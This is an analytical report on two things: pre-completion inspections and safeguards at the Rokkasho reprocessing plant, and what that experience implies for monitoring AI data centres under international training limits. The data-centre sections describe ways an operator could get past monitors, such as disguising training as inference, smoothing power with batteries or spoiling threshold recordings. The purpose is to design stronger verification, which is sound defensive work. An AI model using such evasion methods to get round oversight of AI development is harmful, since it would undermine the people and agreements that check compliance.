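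When the plant was new, workers tested for leaks by sealing one vessel or section of pipe at a time, raising the pressure and looking for drips. They did this before joining the sections, because liquid at Rokkasho flows mainly by gravity and the pipes have no valves to shut off each section. Now the sections are connected and many pipes end inside open tanks, so JNFL cannot seal them to build up pressure, and nobody can enter the cells to look for drips.

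JNFL also has to keep the equipment below normal air pressure, cool the liquid waste and supply air to dilute the hydrogen. Raising the pressure for a test could push radioactive material out. In November 2020 JNFL concluded that it could repeat hardly any of the original pressure and leak tests.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What JNFL does | When its 2020 policy allowed or required it |
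|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | Measures the item, looks at it or runs it | Staff can still carry out the normal test |
| Record check | Reads the results of an earlier test | A record exists and ageing has not changed the result |
| Substitute inspection | Uses other evidence, such as a partial test or work records | The normal test is impossible and there is no valid record |
| Condition assessment | Reviews maintenance, patrols and known faults | Before inspecting any old equipment |

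JNFL was allowed to use valid records for materials and dimensions even where it could repeat the tests, but it had to repeat tests for leaks, appearance and performance wherever it could.

Records are good evidence of the type of steel in a vessel wall, since the normal test is to read the steelmaker's certificate and JNFL does not expect metal fatigue or radiation to weaken the steel in this plant. An old thickness measurement may no longer be valid, because JNFL expects nitric acid to thin walls from the inside and rust to thin ordinary steel from the outside.

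Some substitute inspections are much stronger than others. One of the better ones tests the pumps that remove leaked liquid from trays on the cell floors. During construction, workers went into the cell, poured a measured amount of pure water into the tray and timed the pump. Doing this now would leave a puddle that kept the leak alarm on, and someone would have to enter the cell to remove it. In October 2020 JNFL proposed feeding the pump from a temporary tank through a hose and measuring how fast the receiving tank filled. The test would use dilute nitric acid, because plutonium can form polymers in pure water. JNFL would also calculate whether the temporary route made the pump work harder than the real one; if so, a pump that passed the test could also do its normal job.

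The evidence is much weaker where the new standards require a check that nobody made during construction. For example, the standards put some old equipment in a stricter safety class with different requirements for welds. If JNFL has no suitable records for these welds, it plans to rely on strength calculations and the conditions under which the welders worked. For other inaccessible items, it would use quality-control and site records to argue that workers followed the drawings. Such evidence may show that workers built the equipment correctly, but it reveals little about the equipment's present condition.

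The 2020 substitute for leak-testing process vessels in cells was to monitor the tray underneath and check the record of the original pressure test. The waste leak of January 2009 had shown that monitoring the tray can miss a leak, because the liquid at first evaporated before it reached the gauge. A dry tray is also poor evidence that a line left empty for years is sound, since the line has held no liquid to leak.

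The condition assessment is meant to cover ageing. For each old item, maintenance staff confirm that the maintenance plan addresses the ways the item could deteriorate. They also review inspection and patrol records and check that no known fault remains unrepaired. They attach the result to the inspection report.

These records are uneven. JNFL admitted in 2020 that until fiscal 2019 it had based its maintenance plans on standard advice, mainly from manufacturers. It had not adjusted the plans to how its own equipment was ageing, or evaluated whether the plans worked. A clean record from those years could mean that the equipment was sound, or that nobody had looked for the right fault. Fault reports can also be incomplete. For example, a lamp failure before the 2023 camera blackout went unreported.

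### A corroding tank

Designers of acid tanks work out the minimum safe wall thickness and add a corrosion allowance, which is the metal they expect acid to remove over the tank's design life plus a margin. When a tank was new, inspectors accepted it if:

**measured thickness ≥ minimum thickness + corrosion allowance**

Suppose a tank needs a minimum of 7.5 mm and has an allowance of 2.5 mm. It must measure at least 10.0 mm, and when new it measured 10.6 mm. (These figures are invented, because JNFL explains the method without giving an example in numbers.)

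In 2020 JNFL said that it could not measure many of these tanks again, since they were in closed cells. It planned to estimate the lost metal from the design corrosion rate and the time the wall had been in contact with acid. At 0.05 mm a year for 18 years, the wall would have lost 0.9 mm and would now be 9.7 mm thick. The tank would fail by 0.3 mm. JNFL would then have calculated how long the wall would take to reach its minimum:

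**(9.7 − 7.5) ÷ 0.05 = 44 years**

The tank could pass if this period was long enough, but JNFL had not set a minimum length. In December 2020, JNFL still listed the substitute check of wall thickness, the melter inspection and part of the condition assessment as unfinished.

JNFL has since used thickness measurements from about 40,000 points inside and outside the cells. According to its slides for the NRA's meeting on 7 September 2026, corrosion had stayed within the design margin at every point measured. JNFL therefore changed its policy to use these results together with the inspection records from construction. If the wall of the tank in the example now measures 10.4 mm, acid has removed only 0.2 mm and the full allowance for future corrosion remains. JNFL can then accept the tank by the same standard as when it was new, without the 44-year calculation.

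These measurements are much better evidence than an estimate based on the design corrosion rate. But the new policy also accepts evaluations based on the measurements, so JNFL will probably judge some unreachable walls from readings taken elsewhere. Measurements at separate points could also miss a small area where acid has attacked the steel faster, such as beside a weld.

### How the inspection rules changed in 2026

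In February 2026, JNFL still planned to process its leftover solutions and waste only after completing the plant, according to its *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年2月9日時点）* (2026). The NRA and JNFL then discussed the inspections at four meetings.

On 27 April 2026 JNFL said that it would check the melters for leaks with simulated waste. In May 2025 it had told the Osaka campaign group 美浜の会 that it would inspect them with real waste, according to the group's newsletter, 美浜の会ニュース (2025). The work was to take about six weeks from around October 2026.

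In response to the NRA commissioners' discussion of the plant on 20 May, JNFL promised to add a policy of reducing its stock of liquid waste to its safety rules. For systems already running in the rest of the plant, it would no longer rely only on old inspection results and maintenance records but would also check for leaks with liquid flowing. In June, JNFL reported that it was looking for ways to do the same in idle systems.

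At the meeting on 8 June, JNFL sorted its substitute inspections into types. Some replace missing construction records, while others are needed because staff can test only part of what a system does. For example, JNFL cannot set off the fire-suppression system in its cable trays, and it has no radioactive source strong enough to test a new radiation meter over its full range. The NRA asked JNFL to show that its inspections would cover every requirement in the technical standards.

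JNFL responded on 7 September with a system for tracing each requirement to an inspection. A requirement may concern what equipment does, where it is located, how staff use it, or the assumptions in a safety calculation. JNFL lists the design result for each of the roughly 6,000 items under these headings and chooses inspections from the list. For example, if the safety case assumes a support of a certain size, someone has to confirm that size. The system makes requirements harder to overlook, but it does not strengthen the evidence for any one item.

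| Old equipment | Earlier policy | Policy presented on 7 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Installation and appearance | Records first | Direct inspection in principle |
| Leaks outside the melters | Old test records and signs of leakage | Also leak checks with real solutions where possible |
| Corroding walls | Estimated thickness (2020) | Present measurements, or evaluations based on them |
| Melter leaks | Real waste (2025) | Simulated waste |
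| Melter throughput | Required inspection (2020) | Outside the required inspection |
| Radioactive releases | Test with nuclear material | Records from the active test |

The changes to the leak and wall-thickness checks are improvements. The change to the installation and appearance checks partly restores an older rule. JNFL's November 2020 policy required staff to look at equipment wherever they could see it, but the later policy gave priority to records.

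An earlier version of JNFL's policy required a test with nuclear material to check releases to air and sea. JNFL now prefers to use its records from the active test, which it argues provide a stricter check. For some substances, it compares total releases over much more than a year with the licensed limit for a single year. That is a reasonable argument about the limit, but records of old releases cannot show how well the filters work today.

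According to the NRA's record of the September meeting, the NRA asked JNFL to specify where its inspection policy would use substitute inspections and to expand direct inspection further. JNFL agreed, which meant it was still working out how to inspect the plant less than seven months before the March 2027 completion target.

### The proposed confirmation run

JNFL wants to restart the main process lines to find out whether pipes have blocked or machines no longer work. It would use liquids left from the active test and cut no new fuel. The run would also turn much of the liquid into powder or glass, which is easier to store safely.

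JNFL has to check for leaks as part of the pre-use inspection. The rest of the proposed work is voluntary, and JNFL presents it as an extra effort to make the plant more reliable.

Before the run, JNFL would have to finish certain inspections and obtain a trial-use approval, which would allow it to test the equipment with nuclear material before the plant had passed its final inspection. JNFL was discussing the approval with NRA staff in early August. It would also need approval for a change to its safety rules. One proposed rule would require JNFL to stop reprocessing whenever vitrification stopped, so that liquid waste would not build up. A second change, covering severe accidents and the new standards, could wait until after the run but would have to come before completion.

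Each melter would go through four stages without being shut down between them:

1. Staff heat the melter and make a trial pour with glass beads that imitate waste glass.
2. They feed in simulated waste and use a camera to check the joints for leaks, as the pre-use inspection requires.
3. They switch to real waste, check the pipes that carry it to the melter for leaks, and measure how much waste the melter can process.
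4. They drain the melter.

The other liquids would pass through much of the remaining plant:

| Liquid | What JNFL would do with it |
|---|---|
| Old solvent | Wash and distil it |
| Uranium solution | Process old rinse liquid and make fresh uranium(IV), which helps separate plutonium from uranium |
| Plutonium solution | Send it back through purification and concentrate it again |
| Rinse liquid | Process what remains in the dissolving and separation buildings |
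| Concentrated uranium and plutonium | Turn them into uranium powder and MOX powder |

The plutonium solution needs the most handling. JNFL would move the old concentrate in small amounts, process it together with rinse liquid, and repeat this until the mixture reached a concentration suitable for the evaporator. It would then concentrate the solution and send it to the powder line.

Some liquid would remain at the end because JNFL cannot empty the bottoms of some tanks and some solutions would be too weak to send on. JNFL also plans to keep enough high-level waste to stir the tanks properly and to run the melters steadily in future.

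JNFL considers the run much less hazardous than full operation. The plant now contains about 3% to 9% of the radioactivity assumed in the licence review, depending on the substance. JNFL calculates that if all power failed, hydrogen in the most vulnerable tank would take about 3 hours to reach 8% of the air above the liquid. Staff need about 50 minutes to connect a compressor and supply fresh air. The first tank to boil would start boiling after about 16 hours, and staff could restore cooling in 8.

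The run would provide much better evidence than records of blocked pipes and stuck machinery. However, each line would handle only the liquid available, and the shear would not cut anything. A successful run would show that most of the chemical equipment can still operate, but not that it can run for months at full capacity.

### The dispute over timing and the melter test

JNFL argues that running the plant before completion would improve reliability and reduce the risk from stored liquids. At a press conference on 29 July, the NRA's chairman said that JNFL could do the planned leak test with simulated waste before completion, but denied having told it to process the leftover material. 美浜の会 quotes these remarks in its August slides. In questions prepared for the NRA, campaigners say the chairman considers vitrification before completion unnecessary.

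The chairman objected to the proposal but did not ban it. In September the NRA was still discussing it with JNFL and had not approved it.

美浜の会 suspects that JNFL changed its plan for political reasons. Making glass before completion would give the government and the utilities visible progress to show Aomori's governor, who was blocking fuel shipments to Mutsu. That is plausible, but JNFL also had a technical reason for wanting to find faults before declaring the plant complete.

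The campaigners want JNFL to vitrify the whole stock of liquid waste, with the NRA checking the work as part of the required inspection. Their main complaint is that the melter could pass that inspection without showing that it can process real waste at its design rate of 70 litres an hour.

Until recently, both the NRA and JNFL treated melter throughput as subject to inspection. In July 2020 the NRA told members of the public that JNFL would check the performance of the vitrification equipment in the pre-use inspection, and that the NRA would confirm the result. That November JNFL acknowledged that the technical standards did not require a test of waste processing, but it still classed melter throughput as important to safety because solid glass is safer than liquid waste.

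In December 2025 JNFL reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the inspection should now cover only the safety functions in the current standards, which no longer contain an article that had applied to the melters' performance. By January it planned to check throughput after completion. It later decided to remove the throughput figure from the equipment specifications that the inspection covers.

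JNFL may be right about the current rules, but the safety reason it gave in 2020 still applies. If the melters cannot process liquid waste as fast as the plant produces it, either the waste will accumulate or the plant will have to stop. JNFL's proposed rule on stopping reprocessing would limit the accumulation without resolving any problem with the melters.

In July the NRA's staff told JNFL that they regarded any work beyond checking the technical standards as voluntary. The campaigners want the NRA to examine the melter trial itself instead of leaving it to the regular checks by inspectors stationed at the plant. Their request is reasonable because the NRA never reviewed JNFL's report on the 2013 trials. If the trial remains voluntary, JNFL will probably set the criteria for success, and a poor result might not prevent completion.

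The campaigners also object to using simulated waste to test the melter for leaks, because it lacks the platinum-group metals and radioactive heat that affect how real waste glass pours. They say that streams of glass bent and spilled outside the canister during the active test, which they regard as a failure to contain radioactive material.

Simulated waste is probably adequate for finding a leaking joint, since a gap would let either simulated or real waste through. It is a poor test of whether thick, metal-rich glass will fall straight into the canister. JNFL points to controls that prevent heating for a pour unless a canister is connected, and that stop the pour when the canister reaches the right weight. These would help with a missing or overfull canister, but they do not address what causes the stream of glass to bend. The third stage, which uses real waste, would be more informative.

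That stage would also have to last long enough for any metal buildup to show. In 2007 pouring slowed seriously only in the second half of a 60-canister run, so a short demonstration at 70 litres an hour could succeed before enough metal built up to cause trouble. In July JNFL spoke of "experimental processing", while in August it said that finishing the work of turning liquid into solid would reduce risk across the plant. Its September plan doesn't give a volume of waste or a number of canisters.

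The condition of the melter's brick lining is another point of disagreement. Atsuko Masano, a journalist, reports that JNFL told the April meeting that the missing piece of ceiling brick was not a problem. NRA staff told Masano that a rod had knocked it off during attempts to clear the melter. After an earlier investigation, JNFL had attributed the damage to stress from a heater that cooled too quickly. The cause matters because JNFL can avoid hitting the brick again, but it has to heat and cool the melter whenever the melter is started and stopped. Masano wants the earthquake assessment to account for the damaged bricks.

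### What the run would require of safeguards

JNFL's September plan does not discuss safeguards, so the consequences for inspectors can only be inferred. The main one is that they would have to resume monitoring moving plutonium before the plant was officially complete. The 276 kg of plutonium outside the powder store at the end of 2008 equals about 34 significant quantities. During the run, inspectors would see many legitimate transfers of this plutonium instead of almost none, and would have to compare each with JNFL's declaration.

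They would therefore need a detailed schedule from JNFL, working sampling equipment and enough trained staff when the run began, before any new fuel was cut.

The inspectors would also need a good opening measurement, corrected for decay like the records of the stored powder. If plutonium-241 made up 10% of the 276 kg in 2008, the correction by the end of 2026 would be about 16 kg, or two significant quantities. Inspectors should measure the solutions before JNFL mixes them, because afterwards they could not check each tank against its old records.

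Sending plutonium back through purification would again risk counting the same material twice. Purification should also send most of the accumulated americium into the waste. The new powder would then give different radiation readings from powder stored since 2008, so inspectors could not use an old canister as an exact standard for a new one.

Corrosion too slight to affect safety could still affect safeguards. The wall in the earlier example lost 0.2 mm and passed easily. In a cylindrical tank 1 metre across, the same loss all the way round would increase the volume by about 0.08%. The IAEA's best tank measurements have an error of 0.05%, so the old calibration would no longer be accurate enough for the most important tanks. JNFL's list of pre-use inspections does not include recalibrating tank volumes. Inspectors could use the thickness measurements to decide which tanks to recalibrate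 first.

Rinse liquid from the dissolving building would probably pass through the input accountability tank, since JNFL's diagram of the run includes the tank. Inspectors could then test the tank's gauges with real liquid, although it would contain much less plutonium than freshly dissolved fuel.

JNFL's proposed pump test connects a temporary hose to pipework that leads to plutonium tanks. Inspectors would want to know where JNFL attached such hoses and to confirm that staff had removed them, because a hose left in place could provide an undeclared route out of the process.

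At the end of the run, inspectors would have to measure the new powder canisters and estimate the plutonium left in tanks that JNFL could not empty. The tank records would give their monitoring software its first substantial new data since 2008. But diluting old concentrate and clearing out rinse liquid are not normal production. If inspectors treated these records as routine operation, the software might raise false alarms when JNFL began to process new fuel, or fail to flag an unusual transfer.

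## What the experience suggests for monitoring AI data centres

An AI data centre houses many specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies use the chips for training, which builds an AI model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to answer requests. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrict the largest training runs, and governments would want evidence that others were complying. No international body collects such evidence today. If one did, it might have to install its monitoring equipment before a site ran at full scale, as the IAEA did at Rokkasho.

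Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) matches 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions but does not discuss Rokkasho. No other published work on AI verification appears to use the plant as a case, so the comparison here is an inference from the plant's history that nobody has tested in a data centre.

### What inspectors might install

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the equipment until researchers make substantial progress.

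| Equipment or method | What it would show | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are working, and whether the pattern fits the declared work | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | What data entered or left the site | Detailed designs, open questions about scale |
| Chip-level attestation | Which software a chip loaded | Some features in common use, security against a state unproven |
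| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone moved chips or opened racks | Long used in nuclear safeguards |
| Visiting inspectors | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Usable now, but labour-intensive |

Most of the published experiments concern power. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates into inference. The software detected 48% to 88% of these cases, or at least 98% with an added rule based on the brief dip in power during an update.

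A meter on a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that large training runs alternate about once a second between heavy computing and communication, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. In their simulations, a meter taking at least two readings a second was enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. An operator who greatly varied the work in each cycle could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. The power data were modelled, so the method has not yet been tested at a real site.

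Network taps would record what passes through the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the point where data enters and leaves the site. It computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. The device would make it hard to get the result of secret training out of the building, but it would not directly prevent the training. It depends on physical monitoring, because a hidden cable would bypass it.

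Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Equipping real sites is harder. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about tapping the links between chips, including whether the light signal would need amplifying after a splitter diverts part of it, and how quickly factories could make enough taps.

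With attestation, the chip signs a statement of what software it loaded. Baker and colleagues think this could give the most complete view of how a chip is used, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's design and supply chain. Some existing chips might be too insecure and need replacing.

Cameras and inspectors are much closer to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include monitoring on or attached to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but says it cannot provide continuous monitoring.

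In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down until better tools were ready. If so, inspectors might have to install new monitors in idle buildings, much as they have had to maintain old ones at Rokkasho.

### How a data centre differs from Rokkasho

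**Data centres fill quickly.** According to Epoch AI, a research group, the Colossus 1 site had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early September 2024 and 200,000 by mid-February 2025. Inspectors would usually wait months rather than years for real load, so their equipment would hardly age before its first proper test. But they would have to keep up with the builders. At Rokkasho the IAEA had several years of trials without spent fuel and still had to finish some instruments after the fuel arrived.

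**People can reach the racks.** Inspectors can replace a sensor, trace a cable or open a server years after a data centre opens, which avoids much of the difficulty caused by Rokkasho's sealed cells. But the operator's staff have the same access, and a technician could move a cable in minutes, whereas radiation at Rokkasho keeps everyone away from the pipework. Inspectors would therefore depend less on old calibrations and more on knowing who had touched what since their last visit.

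**Chips become outdated within years.** The H100 led the 2023 expansion, and by October 2026 Nvidia was shipping its next-generation Rubin chips, as Epoch AI notes. A monitor would therefore not have to last decades on one machine. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one model of GPU, and a new model could make their software less accurate even if the probe still worked.

**Software can change every week.** Rokkasho's basic chemistry has stayed the same since the active tests, so old records remain a useful guide to normal operation. A data centre might switch to a new model or a faster inference program within a week. Inspectors would soon be overwhelmed if they treated every change as suspicious, but accepting each change on trust would let the operator pass off training as an update.

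**Computation leaves no fixed quantity to measure afterwards.** If a camera fails at Rokkasho, inspectors can still measure a canister of plutonium the next day. A chip that trained a secret model overnight looks the same in the morning. Energy is conserved, but a power record does not show how many operations a chip performed:

**power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead**

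The operator can change the energy per operation, for example by choosing a different number format or voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this effect on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format, since hidden work may use a faster format. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9% of that capacity.

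Two other checks partly make up for the lack of a material balance. Inspectors can count chips, and Krawec suggests a hardware inventory modelled on the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, though no authority yet exists to demand one. Inspectors can also repeat a computation, which has no equivalent in plutonium accounting. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. By comparison, no foreseeable material balance at Rokkasho could reliably detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly 0.1% of a year's plutonium. But random checks cover only recorded work, and repeating an AI computation exactly is still difficult.

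### What a three-year delay does to fixed limits

Suppose an agreement sets its limits and installs its monitors for a planned site, and the site then opens three years late. In an item of 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time for the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at nine months. Three years is 36 months, so:

**36 ÷ 9 = 4 doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16**

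If the site grows in line with chip sales, it opens with 16 times the computing power that its monitors were meant to cover. The table shows the effect on three limits. The 32-day figure is invented, the 5.9% is the most favourable result for A100 chips, and the last row assumes that network traffic grows as fast as computing power.

| Set at installation | Planned site | Site that opens three years later |
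|---|---|---|
| Time needed for a training run at the legal limit | 32 days | 2 days |
| Hidden work that power checks cannot exclude (5.9% of capacity) | 5.9% of the planned site | 94% of the planned site |
| Share of traffic that the network taps can process | 100% | 6% |

A monthly inspection that would fall within the 32-day run could easily miss the 2-day run. In the second row, the monitor has the same percentage error as before, but the operator could hide almost as much work as the whole planned site could do.

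Other settings could also become outdated. Kimpson and colleagues' facility-power method looks for cycles that repeat between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second. If faster chips pushed the training cycle to three times a second, the software would search the wrong range. A meter taking two readings a second would also be too slow, because capturing a cycle requires more than two readings per cycle.

Sixteenfold growth is only an illustration, because Epoch AI's figure describes worldwide sales. A building with a fixed electricity supply could increase its computing power only as far as newer chips did more work per watt. If its computing power rose fourfold, the run would take 8 days and the taps could process a quarter of the traffic. But Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would rise 35-fold in three years. In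 either case, a limit set in absolute numbers needs a review deadline.

The limit on computing power for AI training might have to fall while a data centre is growing. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kg throughout Rokkasho's delays, but the computing power needed for a dangerous AI model may shrink as methods improve. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that more actors could then break an agreement.

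### Validating monitors under real load

At Rokkasho, trials with simulated waste gave false confidence in the glass melters, and many plutonium instruments could not be calibrated without spent fuel. Data-centre monitors need even stricter testing, because a monitor can work well on genuine declared work and still miss hidden training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU. He fitted the detection software to recordings of permitted work (inference and idle time) and used other recordings of permitted work to set its alarm threshold, with no examples of training in either set. The software still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds.

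Kimpson then trained the software on only one kind of inference but kept idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle time was unlike the training data, which raised the threshold so high that the software missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during permitted work, so an inspector would have thought it was working normally.

Inspectors can check for such a fault with a control run, in which they deliberately train a model to see whether the monitor reacts. The working monitor flagged all such training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%, so a single control run would have exposed the fault. But Kimpson also found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's threshold was enough to hide training that ran alongside inference, while the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. A control run that used only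 ordinary training would miss this fault, so inspectors have to include disguised training as well. They also have to supervise the threshold recordings, since an operator could spoil them by adding a small amount of training.

Staging a test violation should be easier at an AI data centre than at Rokkasho. Inspectors can train a small forbidden model for an hour and then delete it, whereas a realistic diversion exercise at Rokkasho would involve moving plutonium.

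Inspectors would have to make reference recordings over several days or accept many false alarms. Kimpson tried a reference from about four minutes of one inference run, and it flagged 29% of normal inference from other days.

### Why partial load is a poor guide

At Rokkasho, measurement errors would have grown with output, beyond the levels seen in the active tests. In a data centre, the amount of work an operator can hide may instead rise and then fall as the site gets busier.

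Kimpson and colleagues' study of hidden computing sets two limits. The hidden work must fit within the uncertainty about energy use, and it must fit into the time that declared work leaves free. In an invented example, a declared operation can cost anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 units of energy. The operator runs the declared work at 0.8, knowing that inspectors have to allow for 1.2, and spends the difference on hidden operations that also cost 0.8. It can then afford one hidden operation for every two declared ones. Leaving out overhead and assuming that all work runs at the same speed, the limits are:

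| Capacity used for declared work | Energy limit on hidden work | Time limit on hidden work | Most that the operator can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | 10% |

An inspector who tested the site only at 20% and 90% load would conclude that an operator could hide no more than 10%, but the operator could hide more than three times that at two-thirds load. Inspectors should therefore test at several loads, including some in the middle of the range.

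The number of false alarms also grows with the number of GPUs monitored. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 GPUs would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single alarm, but no team could investigate anywhere near that many. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips, and Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs.

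Building a data centre hall by hall lets inspectors test one hall at full load long before the whole site is finished. But they can't test training runs that span several halls until the operator connects those halls.

### Verifying an idle or half-filled site

An agreement should specify from the start how inspectors will verify chips that are not running. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a draft treaty rule under which the operator switches off any hardware that inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors continuously confirm that it stays off. This is simpler than safeguarding idle plutonium, because a chip without power cannot compute.

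"Idle" and "off" need separate definitions. A chip that is on but idle still draws current, and its pattern can change. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle time on one day and 9% on the next. It is much easier to confirm that the current is zero.

| Declared state | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rack | Photographs and a sealed power feed | The operator installs chips between visits |
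| Chips switched off | Zero current, a sealed switch and a list of serial numbers | The operator removes chips or connects another power cable |
| Chips on but idle | Current compared with idle recordings, and little network traffic | Short bursts of hidden work |
| Chips in use | Current, network records and repeated computations | Training disguised as declared work |

A half-filled hall may contain all four states at once, so the declaration has to cover each rack. Otherwise the operator could explain an unexpected rise in power by saying that it had just switched on another row.

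Someone could move switched-off chips to an undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites might fail to detect facilities below about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Inspectors should therefore count idle chips regularly, even when the power meter reads zero.

### Budgeting for replacement and re-validation

At Rokkasho, staff put off replacing obsolete lamps while the completion date kept changing. Data-centre monitors would more often become obsolete than wear out. A current probe might work for 15 years while operators replace the chip it monitors several times, and each new type of chip would need new recordings.

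These recordings take little machine time. If the operator declares ten kinds of work and inspectors record each for an hour on three different days, the total is 30 hours for each type of chip, which is trivial at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Staff time matters more, because an inspector has to make sure that nobody runs training during the recordings. If the software changed every week and inspectors repeated the whole set each time, the work would take up most of one person's working week.

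The initial budget should therefore include these staff costs and spare sensors, and the agreement should specify who pays. Inspectors could save time by first checking each software update against the existing recordings and making new recordings only if the monitor flagged too much normal work.

### Power and lighting outside the operator's control

The cameras that went dark at Rokkasho in 2023 depended on lamps that the operator ran, and cameras in a data centre could too. Network taps and current sensors also need electricity. Batteries and built-in infrared lamps would be a cheap way to keep monitoring going if the lights or power failed.

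A power cut that also shuts down the chips would be less serious in one respect than a blackout at Rokkasho, because all computation would stop, while plutonium remains a risk without power. A failure that disables the monitors while the chips keep running is more dangerous, because nobody can later measure what the chips did. Engineers could reduce this risk by powering the monitors from the same supply as the chips and adding a backup battery. Inspectors would still need to count the chips after any blackout.

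The operator could also interfere without cutting power. Kimpson and colleagues' study of facility meters assumes that the operator controls the equipment between the chips and the meter. A large enough battery there could smooth out the power swings from training until the meter detected almost none of them. Data-centre and grid operators already have good reason to smooth these swings, so inspectors could not treat a battery as proof of cheating. They would need to know where batteries were and test the meter again after any change.

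### A commissioning sequence

The operator could open each part of a site once that part's monitors pass a test, rather than on a fixed date. The following sequence is based on both the AI experiments and the experience at Rokkasho.

| Stage | What inspectors do | What triggers a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Empty building | Trace power and data cables, then install sensors and cameras | A new cable, power supply or battery |
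| First rack | Supervise recordings of all declared work over several days, then run ordinary and disguised training | A new type of chip or work, or a software update that changes the signal |
| First full hall | Test at low, middle and full load, count false alarms, and switch off lights and power | Growth of a quarter in computing power or traffic |
| Connected halls | Train one model across several halls | A link to another hall or site |
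| Idle or part-filled hall | Record serial numbers and seal switches | A broken seal, a camera gap or a chip switched on |
| Normal operation | Make unannounced control runs and repeat random computations | A missed control run or an unexplained alarm |

The 25% growth limit is a judgement. At Epoch AI's rate, a site growing in line with chip sales would reach it about every three months. If the opening were delayed by nine months, inspectors would also review every fixed limit, because the computing power sold per quarter would have doubled by then.

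Operators would probably object, fairly, that testing the first rack and hall delays the use of expensive chips. After that, inspectors could test one hall while builders filled the next. If a monitor failed its test, the operator could keep using the other halls and leave that one switched off until inspectors fixed the problem.

Larger sites need more frequent control runs. If a monitor fails one, inspectors can no longer trust anything it has recorded since it last passed. The interval between runs should therefore be shorter than the time an operator would need to complete a forbidden training run. In the earlier example, this means a control run at least once every 32 days at the planned site, and at least every other day at the site that opens three years late.
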